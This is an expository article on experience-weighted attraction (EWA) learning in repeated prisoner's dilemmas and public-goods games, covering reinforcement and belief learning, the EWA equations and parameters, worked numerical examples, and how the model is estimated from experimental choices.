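# Experience-weighted attraction learning in repeated social dilemmas

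## Repeated social dilemmas and the two older accounts of learning

Experience-weighted attraction learning (EWA) is a mathematical model of how people change their choices when they play the same game many times. In game theory, a game is any situation in which a person's earnings depend on other people's choices as well as their own. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published the model in 1999. It gives each of a player's possible choices a running score, called an "attraction". The score depends on the payoffs the player received and on foregone payoffs, which are what the unchosen options would have paid.

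Camerer and Ho built EWA from two older accounts of learning. In reinforcement learning, people repeat actions that have earned them good payoffs. In belief learning, they forecast what others will do and favour the action with the best expected payoff.

Social dilemmas are a hard test for all of these models. In a social dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all earn more if everyone cooperates than if no one does. If people drift towards the choice that pays them best, cooperation should die out, but in experiments this happens only some of the time.

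### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It therefore earns more in either case, but two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

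Only the ranking of the four payoffs makes this game a dilemma, and experimenters have used many other sets of payoffs. Their sizes still matter for a learning model because it uses the payoffs themselves, so losing 10 by cooperating with a defector is a different experience from getting nothing.

The public-goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of n players receives an endowment ω and decides how much of it, x, to put into a common project. Player i earns

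payoff = ω − xᵢ + r × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

where r is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each group member earns from one contributed unit. A player who contributes one more unit gives up 1 and gets back r. If r is below 1, that is a loss, and it is the same loss whatever the others contribute. The group as a whole receives n times r from the unit, so if nr is above 1 the group gains. Both conditions together make the dilemma.

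*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used a typical version of the public goods game, with groups of four, 20 tokens per player and r = 0.4. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every group member, including the contributor, for a total of 1.6. Each player earns 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44, the highest possible payoff, while the other three earn 24 each.

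### Who meets whom, and for how long

What players can hope to achieve depends partly on how the experimenter matches them. When partners stay fixed, a player can reward or punish what the partner did earlier. With random rematching, the experimenter reshuffles pairs or groups after every round. Fischbacher and Gächter chose random rematching to limit such strategic motives. Their participants still had a 72 percent chance of meeting any given member of their first group again, but play was anonymous, so they could not recognise that person or retaliate for earlier choices.

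The other feature is the length of the game. Suppose two money-maximising players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

This reasoning starts from a known last round, which an indefinitely repeated game does not have. After each round the game continues with some probability q, the continuation probability. A complete repeated game against one partner is called a supergame. If q = 0.75, a supergame lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, steady cooperation then earns an expected 4 × 3 = 12. Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the three further rounds expected, or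 8 in all. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating with such a partner earns at least as much as defecting whenever q is at least one half. The supergame therefore need not be a dilemma, even though each single round is one.

Experimenters combine these features freely. Players often keep one partner within a supergame and change partners between supergames, which lets them learn about the repeated game itself. In other designs, the experimenter fixes the number of rounds but does not announce it.

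A learning model has to explain two broad patterns. In public-goods experiments, people first contribute a moderate part of their endowment, and contributions then fall, as they did in all six of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can rise or fall. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes experiments in which cooperation grew between fixed partners and ended far lower when partners changed every round.

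### Reinforcement learning

Choices that led to good outcomes become more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning, and psychologists call it the law of effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1898, and it has since been found in both animals and people. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, turned it into a model simple enough to simulate whole experiments. Each player starts with a number, called a propensity, for every available choice. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the choice just made and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of a choice is its propensity divided by the sum of all propensities.

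Suppose a player, Ana, begins with a propensity of 5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so she chooses each with probability one half. In the first round she and her partner Ben both cooperate, and she earns 3. Her propensity to cooperate rises to 8, and her probability of cooperating rises to 8/13, or 62 percent. The 5 she would have earned by defecting does not affect the calculation.

If the same round had come late in a long game, with both propensities at 50, the 3 points would have moved her only from 50 to about 51.5 percent. Learning in the model is therefore quick at first and slow later, another regularity that Roth and Erev took from psychology. They also tried a version with forgetting, in which all propensities shrink a little after each round so that new payoffs always keep some influence.

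Under the basic rule, being exploited in the prisoner's dilemma does not directly make a player less cooperative. If Ana cooperates and Ben defects, she earns 0, adds 0 to her propensity to cooperate, and is exactly as likely to cooperate as before. She becomes less cooperative only when she happens to defect and collects the payoff.

### Belief learning

A belief learner uses the other player's past moves to forecast their next one, then chooses the best reply. In the simplest version, Cournot response (named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot), the player expects the partner to repeat their last move. In fictitious play, the forecast is the average of all the partner's past moves. Weighted fictitious play lies between the two, with each round's weight shrinking by a constant factor as time passes. A factor of 1 gives fictitious play, and a factor of 0 gives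 Cournot response.

Real players seem to spread over this range. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman found some players whose choices fitted the long memory of fictitious play, some whose choices fitted Cournot's short memory, and others in between. In the public-goods game, Fischbacher and Gächter asked people each round what they expected others to contribute. The answers resembled a weighted average of others' contributions in the previous round and the person's own previous expectation. Averaging this way every round produces the same pattern of shrinking weights on older contributions.

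Now suppose Ana is a belief learner in the round where both players cooperated, and she starts as if she had already seen Ben cooperate once and defect once. The table shows her forecast and the payoffs she expects from each choice, using a factor of one half for weighted fictitious play.

| | Chance that Ben cooperates | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 1/2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
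| After it, fictitious play | 2/3 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| After it, weighted fictitious play | 3/4 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| After it, Cournot response | 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Defecting is the better reply in every row, as in any social dilemma. A belief learner who always chose the best reply would therefore defect in every round, whatever the other player did. People are less consistent than that, so modellers usually let the probability of a choice rise with its payoff advantage but never reach certainty. Under this rule, Ben's cooperation makes Ana *more* likely to defect, because it raises the advantage of defecting from 1.5 to somewhere between 1.67 and 2. The same round made the reinforcement learner more likely to cooperate.

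If Ben had defected, the belief-learning Ana would have lowered her forecast of his cooperation. That would have shrunk the advantage she expected from defecting and made her slightly more cooperative. Neither version of Ana retaliates against defection or cooperates to return a favour.

Belief learning does even worse in the linear public-goods game. Keeping a token earns 1 − r more than contributing it, whatever the others do. With r = 0.4, the advantage is 0.6 per token whether Ana expects the others to contribute everything or nothing. If her choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected payoff, they are the same in round ten as in round one, so the model cannot produce a decline in contributions. Yet Fischbacher and Gächter found that people who expected more from others did contribute more. Belief learning may therefore describe quite well how people form expectations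 in this game but misdescribe how those expectations affect their contributions.

In both accounts, players also respond only to past play. They do not consider how today's move will change the partner's behaviour tomorrow, and Erev and Roth call such models "foresight-free". That effect on the partner made cooperation profitable in the supergame with q = 0.75.

### Why economists saw two kinds of process

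Part of the reason is that the two ideas have different origins. Reinforcement came from laboratory psychology, much of it done with animals. The economist Ulrich Berger recounts that George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as an algorithm for finding the value of a zero-sum game, and that theorists later hoped players' beliefs would always converge to an equilibrium under it.

The two rules also seem to need different information, and lecture slides from Heidelberg University still sort learning theories by what information they require. A reinforcement learner uses her own past choices and what they earned. A player using fictitious play needs to know the other player's past choices and her own payoff table. Someone who knows nothing about the game, not even that there is another player, can learn by reinforcement but cannot form beliefs about an opponent.

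Roth and Erev ruled out fictitious play for a practical reason. As they understood it, fictitious play requires players to observe each other's full strategies. They studied games in which players move in turn, such as ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it. A proposer whose offer is rejected does not learn which other offers would have succeeded. Roth and Erev also preferred not to model beliefs, which nobody could observe in the data.

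That objection is much weaker in a one-round social dilemma, because Ana sees Ben's move, or the sum of her group's contributions, and can work out exactly what each of her other choices would have earned her. It applies again when people learn about plans for the whole supergame. After an hour of mutual cooperation, Ana cannot observe what Ben would have done had she defected.

Finally, the two accounts seem to differ in what the player learns. A reinforcement learner finds out which choices work, while a belief learner finds out what other people are like and then calculates what to do. That sounds like the difference between habit and reasoning, so economists tested the models against each other. Some work did cover both; *Learning and Decision Costs* presented a general scheme of noisy responses to past experience that included fictitious play and psychological "stimulus" learning. But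 Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, still introduced the two accounts as "apparent rivals" before showing mathematically that their expected movements are much alike. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, describe both as reinforcement rules that differ in how they treat the payoffs of choices the player did not make.

### How researchers score a learning model

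Before each round, a learning model assigns a probability to every available choice. The standard score, the log-likelihood, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the choices people then made. A choice to which the model gave 80 percent adds −0.22, and one to which it gave 1 percent adds −4.61, so confident wrong predictions lower the score sharply. The score can't exceed zero, and closer to zero is better. Assigning 50 percent to each of two options over 100 choices scores −69.3, a useful baseline for any model of the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers estimate a model's parameters by searching for the values that maximize the score.

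A flexible model can score well by fitting noise in one data set. Out-of-sample prediction guards against this by estimating the parameters on some of the data and scoring the model on the rest without changing them. Camerer and colleagues fitted models to 70 percent of the subjects in each game and predicted the choices of the other 30 percent. Besides the log-likelihood, they reported the hit rate, the share of choices that matched the option the model rated most likely. The hit rate is easier to interpret but cruder, because a correct prediction made with 51 percent confidence counts as much as one made with 99 percent. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, used a harder test, simulating each experiment with parameters estimated from the other experiments.

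Testing models on data held back from fitting can change which one looks better. In *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), the working paper that became Camerer and Ho's article, reinforcement models often beat belief models on the data used for fitting but did worse on the data held back.

Researchers must also choose whether to give the model each player's true history and have it predict only the next move, or to simulate the whole experiment. Camerer and colleagues tried both methods in several studies and drew the same conclusions from each. But the choice matters more in social dilemmas than in most games, because once real partners have settled into cooperation, a model given their history starts every prediction from that cooperation, while simulated partners have to reach it on their own.

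## How EWA turns payoffs into choices

From one round to the next, an EWA player keeps an attraction for each option and a single number for how much experience those attractions are based on. Two equations update these values after every round, and a third turns the attractions into choice probabilities. The examples and derivations below follow from these three equations, except where the text cites a source.

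### The three equations

The experience weight N comes first:

N(t) = φ(1 − κ) × N(t − 1) + 1

After each round, the player keeps a share of her old experience and adds 1 for the new round. With N(0) = 1, φ = 0.9 and κ = 0, the experience weight rises from 1 to 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, give the general long-run value as 1 / (1 − φ(1 − κ)).

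The second equation updates the attraction of each option j:

Aⱼ(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼ × πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

Here πⱼ(t) is the payoff that option j earned, or would have earned, given what the others did in round t. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for every other option. The old attraction is weighted by past experience, discounted by φ, and the new payoff counts as one round of experience.

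The third equation gives the probability of choosing option j in the next round:

Pⱼ(t + 1) = exp(λAⱼ(t)) / [the sum of exp(λAₖ(t)) over all options k]

Economists call this the logit rule. It depends only on the differences between attractions. If the attraction of cooperating is 1 higher than that of defecting and λ = 1, the player cooperates with probability 0.73, whether the two attractions are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

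*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* uses a separate parameter, ρ, in place of the φ(1 − κ) in the first equation above. The two forms describe the same model, but κ makes it easier to see the older theories as special cases.

### What the parameters mean

The foregone-payoff weight δ is the most distinctive part of the model. Camerer and colleagues connect it with imagination, regret, and the reliability of a player's information about foregone payoffs. They also suggest, as a rough psychological reading, that a fast, automatic process reinforces whatever the player did, while a slow, deliberate one checks whether another option would have done better. On this reading, δ measures the strength of the slow process. Ana can always work out the foregone payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, so a δ below 1 there must mean that she gives it less weight than the payoff she received.

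The decay parameter φ can reflect forgetting, but Camerer and colleagues are more interested in another interpretation. People may deliberately discard old evidence because they think their surroundings are changing, much as firms replace equipment sooner when technology changes quickly.

The accumulation parameter κ controls how large attractions can grow. Suppose an option pays 3 in every round and φ = 0.9. When κ = 0, its attraction settles at 3 because it is an average of payoffs. When κ = 1, the payoffs add up and the attraction approaches 30. The gaps between the options' attractions also grow tenfold, so at the same λ the player chooses the better option much more consistently.

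The effect of φ also depends on κ. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, worked this out for Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. When attractions are averages, a longer memory steadies play because each new payoff counts for less. When they are sums, new payoffs keep their full weight and old ones accumulate, so a longer memory makes players swing hard from one move to the other. The effect of memory changes sign where κ equals 1 − φ.

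The starting value N(0) is the strength of the player's beliefs before the first round. Camerer and colleagues found that its value made little difference to their fits and set it to 1.

The sensitivity λ runs from 0, where the player picks at random, to infinity, where she always picks the option with the highest attraction. Its value depends on the unit of payment, so a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.01 with payoffs in cents. A later version of the model, self-tuning EWA, computes the other parameters from each player's experience and leaves only λ to estimate.

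To apply the equations, a player needs to know her own payoff table, her own last choice and what the others did. According to a table in the course notes *Why Learning in Games?*, she needs the others' payoffs only to form her first expectations, and never to update. If Ana exploits Ben, her attractions reflect the 5 she gained but not the 0 he received.

### The older models as special cases

Fixing some of the parameters turns EWA into the learning models that came before it.

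| Model | δ | κ | φ | What an attraction then is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | 1 | any | Sum of the payoffs the option brought, with older ones shrunk if φ is below 1 |
| Averaged reinforcement | 0 | 0 | any | Average payoff, counting 0 for rounds in which the player chose something else |
| Cournot response | 1 | any | 0 | What the option pays against the other player's last move |
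| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 | Expected payoff under a forecast that favours recent moves |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 0 | 1 | Expected payoff under the average of all past moves |

In the strict versions of the last three, λ is infinite, so the player always plays the best reply. Researchers fit noisy versions, with a finite λ, to data.

Camerer and colleagues plot δ, κ and φ as the three axes of a cube. The older models are at its corners and along its edges, and real players' parameter values may fall anywhere inside.

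Roth and Erev's reinforcement model fits the first row only in part. As *Why Learning in Games?* explains, it updates attractions in the same way but sets the probability of each choice equal to that choice's share of the total attraction. Under that rule, one round of mutual cooperation brought Ana's probability of cooperating to 62 percent early in the game but only 51.5 percent late in the game. The logit rule with λ = 1 gives 95 percent both times, because the gap between her two attractions is 3 in each case. So when attractions simply add up under a logit rule, learning doesn't slow down with practice. In EWA, learning slows because N grows, which requires κ below 1.

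The course notes also describe a variant of Roth and Erev's model, with a parameter for experimentation, that has no exact counterpart in EWA. This variant credits unchosen options with a small share of the payoff the player received. After mutual cooperation, it would credit defection with a share of the 3 the player received, while EWA would use a share of the 5 the player would have earned by defecting.

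### Why belief learning is a kind of reinforcement

The table's rows for fictitious play are surprising because fictitious play relies on a forecast and the attraction equation contains none. Camerer and Ho nevertheless showed that the two procedures give identical numbers. For the prisoner's dilemma, the proof takes four steps.

1. Ana keeps a tally for each of Ben's moves, h(C) for cooperating and h(D) for defecting. After every round she multiplies both tallies by φ and adds 1 to the tally of the move she has just seen. This is weighted fictitious play.

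2. Let N be the sum of the tallies. Each round multiplies it by φ and adds 1, so N(t) = φN(t − 1) + 1. This is the experience equation with κ = 0.

3. Ana's forecast that Ben will cooperate is h(C)/N, and her forecast that he will defect is h(D)/N. If option j pays πⱼ(C) against a cooperator and πⱼ(D) against a defector, she expects it to earn Eⱼ = [h(C) × πⱼ(C) + h(D) × πⱼ(D)] / N.

4. Now she updates the tallies inside that expression. The old parts of the tallies contribute φ times last round's numerator, which was N(t − 1) × Eⱼ(t − 1). The added 1 contributes the payoff of option j against the move Ben actually made, which is πⱼ(t). Therefore

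Eⱼ(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × Eⱼ(t − 1) + πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

Expected payoffs follow the attraction equation with δ = 1, where a player counts foregone payoffs in full.

We can check this with the earlier belief-learning example. Ana began as if she had seen Ben cooperate once and defect once, so N(0) = 2, and she expected 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Then Ben cooperated. With φ = 0.5, the experience weight stays at 2. The attraction equation gives (0.5 × 2 × 1.5 + 3) / 2 = 2.25 for cooperating and (0.5 × 2 × 3 + 5) / 2 = 4 for defecting. She reached the same values before by raising her forecast of Ben's cooperation to 3/4.

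An experimenter therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a player forms forecasts or simply keeps track of the payoffs she missed. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as the stated expectations that Fischbacher and Gächter collected.

The equivalence holds only if the starting attractions are expected payoffs under some belief. In a social dilemma, defecting has a higher expected payoff than cooperating under any belief, so a player who starts with equal attractions is not yet strictly a belief learner, even at δ = 1. With φ = 0.9, κ = 0 and N(0) = 1, the starting values make up 47 percent of the attractions after one round, but only 5 percent after ten.

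### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

This example uses the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with φ = 0.9, κ = 0, λ = 1 and N(0) = 1. Ana starts with an attraction of 2 for each move, so she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the first round, both players cooperate.

The experience weight rises to 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. Ana cooperated, so her payoff of 3 counts in full, and the attraction of cooperating becomes (0.9 × 1 × 2 + 3) / 1.9 = 2.53. Defecting would have paid 5, so its attraction becomes (1.8 + 5δ) / 1.9, and δ determines which option has the higher attraction.

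| δ | Attraction of cooperating | Attraction of defecting | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 3.58 | 0.26 |

After the same rewarding round, one player cooperates fairly reliably and another defects three times out of four. At δ = 0, the attraction of defecting halves even though Ana has learned nothing bad about it, because averaging counts a round in which she didn't defect as a zero payoff for defecting.

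The next table shows how far each of the other three outcomes of a round pushes Ana towards cooperating. Each number is the weighted payoff of cooperating minus the weighted payoff of defecting, before the division by N.

| What happened | Formula | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 − 5δ | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Ana cooperates, Ben defects | −δ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Ana defects, Ben cooperates | 3δ − 5 | −5 | −3.5 | −2 |
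| Both defect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only mutual cooperation can push Ana towards cooperating, and only when δ is low enough. In the last column, she moves 2 towards defecting if Ben cooperated and 1 if he defected, whatever she did herself. In the middle column, if Ana has just cooperated, she becomes more cooperative after Ben cooperates and less so after he defects. This resembles human reciprocity, though it comes only from the payoffs. The resemblance ends when Ana has just defected, because Ben's cooperation then pushes her hardest towards defecting again.

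### When mutual cooperation stays attractive

Suppose both players go on cooperating. Write M for the mutual-cooperation payoff, T for the temptation payoff (what a defector earns against a cooperator) and G for the lead of cooperating over defecting. Subtracting one attraction equation from the other gives

G(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × G(t − 1) + M − δT] / N(t)

Each round adds the same amount, M − δT, while the influence of the starting gap fades. With φ below 1, the lead settles at

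G = (M − δT) × (1 − φ(1 − κ)) / (1 − φ)

The two factors after M − δT are positive, so cooperating stays the more attractive move only if

M > δT

With payoffs of 3 and 5, δ must be below 0.6. This condition doesn't depend on the other parameters or on the payoffs for mutual defection and for being exploited. If φ = 1, the starting lead may not fade, but later payoffs eventually outweigh it, so the condition is the same. The estimates of δ in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* are generally around 0.5, which would narrowly meet the condition. Galla and Farmer cite estimates from 0 to 0.94, so published values fall on both sides of 0.6.

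Being the more attractive move is not the same as being a safe bet. If Ben keeps cooperating and Ana happens to do so as well, her probability of cooperating approaches these values, still with φ = 0.9 and λ = 1:

| δ | Averaged payoffs (κ = 0) | Summed payoffs (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |

At δ = 0.5 and κ = 0, Ana passes the test but still defects in 38 percent of rounds. If Ben is the same kind of player, both cooperate in only 39 percent of rounds, so they don't sustain the steady cooperation that the calculation assumed.

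### What happens when both players learn

Pangallo and colleagues studied the whole process, with two EWA players responding to each other in games with two moves each. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed that players meet so many times between updates that the frequency of each move equals its probability. For players who forget nothing (φ = 1) and have κ > 0, they found the same condition, M > δT. If it holds and the players start close enough to full cooperation, their probability of cooperating goes to 1. In their example, M is two thirds of T, so cooperation can last when δ is below 2/3.

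Mutual defection is also stable in their example, at every value of δ. Meeting the condition therefore makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, and which outcome the players reach depends on where they start. Pangallo and colleagues connect this result with what the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache had earlier called stochastic collusion, in which two reinforcement learners start cooperating by chance and continue because neither learns that defecting would give a higher payoff.

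Pangallo and colleagues proved that when δ = 1 and κ = 1, any memory loss (φ < 1) makes every pair of fully certain choices unstable, including mutual defection. With memory loss, the gap between attractions stops growing, so the players' choices always remain partly random. The same reasoning applies at lower δ and explains why κ matters so much for cooperation.

The effect is large in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The figures here assume two identical players with δ = 0.5, φ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and treat frequencies as probabilities, as Pangallo and colleagues do. With averaged payoffs, there is only one resting point, where each player cooperates in about 22 percent of rounds, almost the same as the 23 percent for belief learners with the same λ. With summed payoffs, there are two stable resting points. At one, each player cooperates about 99 percent of the time, and at the other,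 almost never. Players who start at fifty-fifty end up at the second. The table of pushes shows why cooperation is hard to build. One round in which Ana defects while Ben cooperates moves her 3.5 towards defecting, and it takes seven rounds of mutual cooperation to reverse that, even before any forgetting.

Real players respond to single moves, so a lucky run of cooperation might still lead a pair to the better resting point. Pangallo and colleagues simulated players who see one move at a time and found that chance mostly added noise to the results. But they kept δ at 1, so the simulations don't show how often cooperation would survive at lower values.

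A more basic limit is that players here have attractions only to single moves. Pangallo and colleagues note that people in prisoner's-dilemma experiments also use plans such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. They consider their assumption more realistic when strangers from a large population meet once, since players then can't base a plan on a partner's past behaviour.

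### Public goods: the others cancel out

Belief learners in the public-goods game do not respond to what the others contribute, and the equations extend this to every player with δ = 1, whatever her κ and her starting attractions. Let X be the total that the other group members contribute. A player who contributes k tokens earns

ω − (1 − r)k + rX

At δ = 1, every option receives this payoff in full, so the term rX raises all attractions by the same amount and cancels when the logit rule compares two options. Each round therefore adds −(1 − r)k, before the division by N, to the difference in attraction between contributing k tokens and contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

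Two such players who start with the same attractions will therefore have the same choice probabilities in every later round, even if one is grouped with full contributors and the other with free riders. This means that neither can be a conditional cooperator. The result assumes that the payoffs in the equation are the player's own earnings, and it might not hold in a model with social preferences.

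This player's contributions can still fall over time, which a strict belief learner's cannot. Suppose Ana starts with equal attractions for all options, with r = 0.4, φ = 0.9 and N(0) = 1. If κ = 0, the attraction of giving 20 tokens is 12 / 1.9 = 6.3 below that of giving nothing after one round, and the gap then widens towards 12. If κ = 1, it widens towards 120. In both cases, the others' behaviour has no effect on the timing of the decline.

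When δ is below 1, the contributions of others do affect Ana's choices. Her chosen option is credited with its whole payoff and the other options with only a fraction of theirs, so her last choice gains an extra lead of (1 − δ) × rX over every alternative. Suppose the endowment is 20 tokens, r = 0.4, δ = 0.5, there are three other players, and Ana considers only giving 10 tokens or keeping everything. The table shows the lead her choice gains over the alternative in one round, again before the division by N.

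| Ana's choice | The others give nothing | The others give 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Give 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Keep everything | 13 | 19 |

Generous partners add 6 to the lead in both rows, which makes a contributor more likely to contribute again and a free rider more likely to free ride again. Among people who have just contributed, this would look like conditional cooperation. The free riders' behavior shows that it isn't, because a true conditional cooperator who had kept everything would want to give more after seeing the others give.

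### Adding a constant to every payoff

The endowment ω also cancels at δ = 1, but not at lower values. More generally, Pangallo and colleagues show that at δ = 1 a two-by-two game affects learning only through certain differences between payoffs. At lower δ, the payoff levels also matter. Adding 10 to every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma therefore changes EWA's predictions when δ is below 1, even though the incentives stay the same.

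The next table repeats the worked round, in which both players cooperate, with three versions of the game.

| Payoffs | Cooperation stays attractive if δ is below | Next probability of cooperating, δ = 0.5 | The same, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 3, 1, −1, −2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Large positive payoffs reinforce whichever option a player chooses, because even a disappointing payoff adds more to that option than a fraction of a slightly higher payoff adds to the alternative. Negative payoffs push players away from the option they chose. In the third version, mutual defection gives each player −1, so a player with δ = 0 moves away from defecting after it, whereas the same outcome reinforced defection in the first version. By contrast, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number leaves the thresholds unchanged, and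 a change in λ can offset its other effects.

The model therefore needs a zero point, which is chosen partly by convention. Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff in the game from every payoff before fitting, which avoids negative payoffs. This makes all three versions in the table identical to the first, so the arbitrary bonus no longer matters.

But subtracting the minimum brings the payoff for being exploited into the condition for stable cooperation. If S is that payoff and, as usual, the lowest, the condition becomes M − S > δ(T − S). Suppose S is −5 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay at 5, 3 and 1. After the subtraction, mutual cooperation counts as 8 and temptation as 10, so cooperation is stable for δ below 0.8 rather than 0.6. So in the model, a worse payoff for being exploited makes cooperation easier to sustain, even though neither player receives that payoff while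 both cooperate.

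## Estimating EWA from choices, and how far to trust the estimates

Under EWA, whether cooperation can last depends heavily on δ, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from people's choices. A modest error in the estimate can reverse the prediction. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, cooperation stays the more attractive move after mutual cooperation at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.7. As before, the worked examples follow from the model's equations except where the text cites a source.

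### From a record of play to parameter values

Estimating EWA requires the payoff table and a record of every player's choice in every round. The researcher picks trial values for the parameters, runs the EWA equations through one player's history, and records the probability the model assigned to each choice the player made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole sequence, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood.

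Suppose Ana and Ben play four rounds. The table shows the probability that EWA assigns to each of Ana's choices at three values of δ, with φ = 0.9, κ = 0, λ = 1, N(0) = 1 and equal starting attractions.

| Round | Ana | Ben | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
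| 4 | Defects | Defects | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Log-likelihood | | | −3.11 | −2.50 | −2.66 |

Pure reinforcement (δ = 0) predicts round two well and round three badly, because being exploited barely changes the choices of a player who ignores foregone payoffs. With δ = 1 the pattern reverses. The best value of δ is about 0.65, which scores −2.47, compared with −2.77 for guessing 50 percent every time.

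Four choices provide little evidence about δ. A standard 5 percent test rejects a parameter value if its log-likelihood is at least 1.92 below the maximum. Three players with exactly this record would be enough to reject δ = 0, but rejecting δ = 1 would take about ten, even if the researcher knew all the other parameters.

In practice the researcher doesn't know the parameter values. She adds up the scores of all players and has a computer search for the combination of values with the highest total. But a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Suppose Ana and Ben cooperate in every round. Each round then pushes Ana's attractions by 3 − 5δ, and the logit rule multiplies the result by λ, so only the product λ(3 − 5δ) affects her choices. A player with δ = 0.5 and λ = 1 has exactly the same probabilities in every round as a player with δ = 0 and λ = 1/6. Data from steady cooperation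 therefore can't distinguish the two players, even though the first gives half weight to the payoffs she missed and the second ignores them.

Other outcomes can distinguish the two players. If Ben exploits Ana, the push is −δ, which is −0.5 for the first player (δ = 0.5) and zero for the second (δ = 0). So pairs who settle down quickly reveal little about how they learn, and most of the information about δ comes from pairs whose play goes back and forth.

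### Starting attractions

The equations also need initial attractions, from before the first round. The logit rule depends only on differences between attractions, so a prisoner's dilemma needs one starting value, the initial attraction of cooperating minus that of defecting. A public-goods game with contributions from 0 to 20 tokens needs twenty starting values, which is a lot to estimate from a short experiment.

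Camerer and colleagues usually avoid this by "burning in" the model, which means choosing starting attractions that reproduce the choices people made in the first round. If 60 percent of players cooperate at first, cooperation's starting attraction must exceed defection's by ln(0.6/0.4)/λ, or 0.41 when λ = 1. The model then can't explain first-round choices, and it gives every player the same initial leaning.

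They also tried to predict the first round with a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which some players choose at random and the others take one or more steps of reasoning, each assuming that everybody else takes fewer. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of about one or two in two of their three data sets. Across their seven test games, this method predicted almost as well as burning in.

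The cognitive hierarchy model looks much less promising for social dilemmas. Defecting pays more whatever the others do, so anyone who reasons even one step defects, and only the random players ever cooperate. With an average of one step, 37 percent of players choose at random and half of those cooperate, so the cooperation rate is 18 percent. With an average of two steps, the rate is 7 percent. The same percentages apply to the share of tokens contributed in a linear public-goods game, but real people begin with moderate contributions.

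### When players can't see what they missed

EWA needs a foregone payoff for every unchosen option. In a public-goods game, a player can often work these out even if the experimenter tells her only her own earnings. If Ana has 20 tokens, contributes 10 and earns 22 with r = 0.4, the others must have contributed 20 in total. She can then calculate how much she would have earned by contributing a different amount.

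When players cannot know their foregone payoffs, the researcher has to assume what players imagine those payoffs to be. Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008) compared three assumptions: players use the last payoff they received from an option, guess the foregone payoff correctly, or average all the payoffs that remain possible given what they saw. All three improved EWA's predictions.

People who don't know their foregone payoffs may also estimate them by watching others. Camerer and colleagues suggest that imitating a similar, successful player is a rough way to infer a high foregone payoff. They also note that a player who knows only which direction would have paid better, and reinforces options near her own choice, will seem to move step by step towards the best reply.

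### Paying for extra parameters

Camerer and colleagues count five parameters for EWA and two each for the belief and reinforcement models they compare it with. Since EWA contains those models as special cases, it can never fit the estimation data worse than those models. A better fit to those data is not evidence for EWA until the researcher has corrected for its added flexibility.

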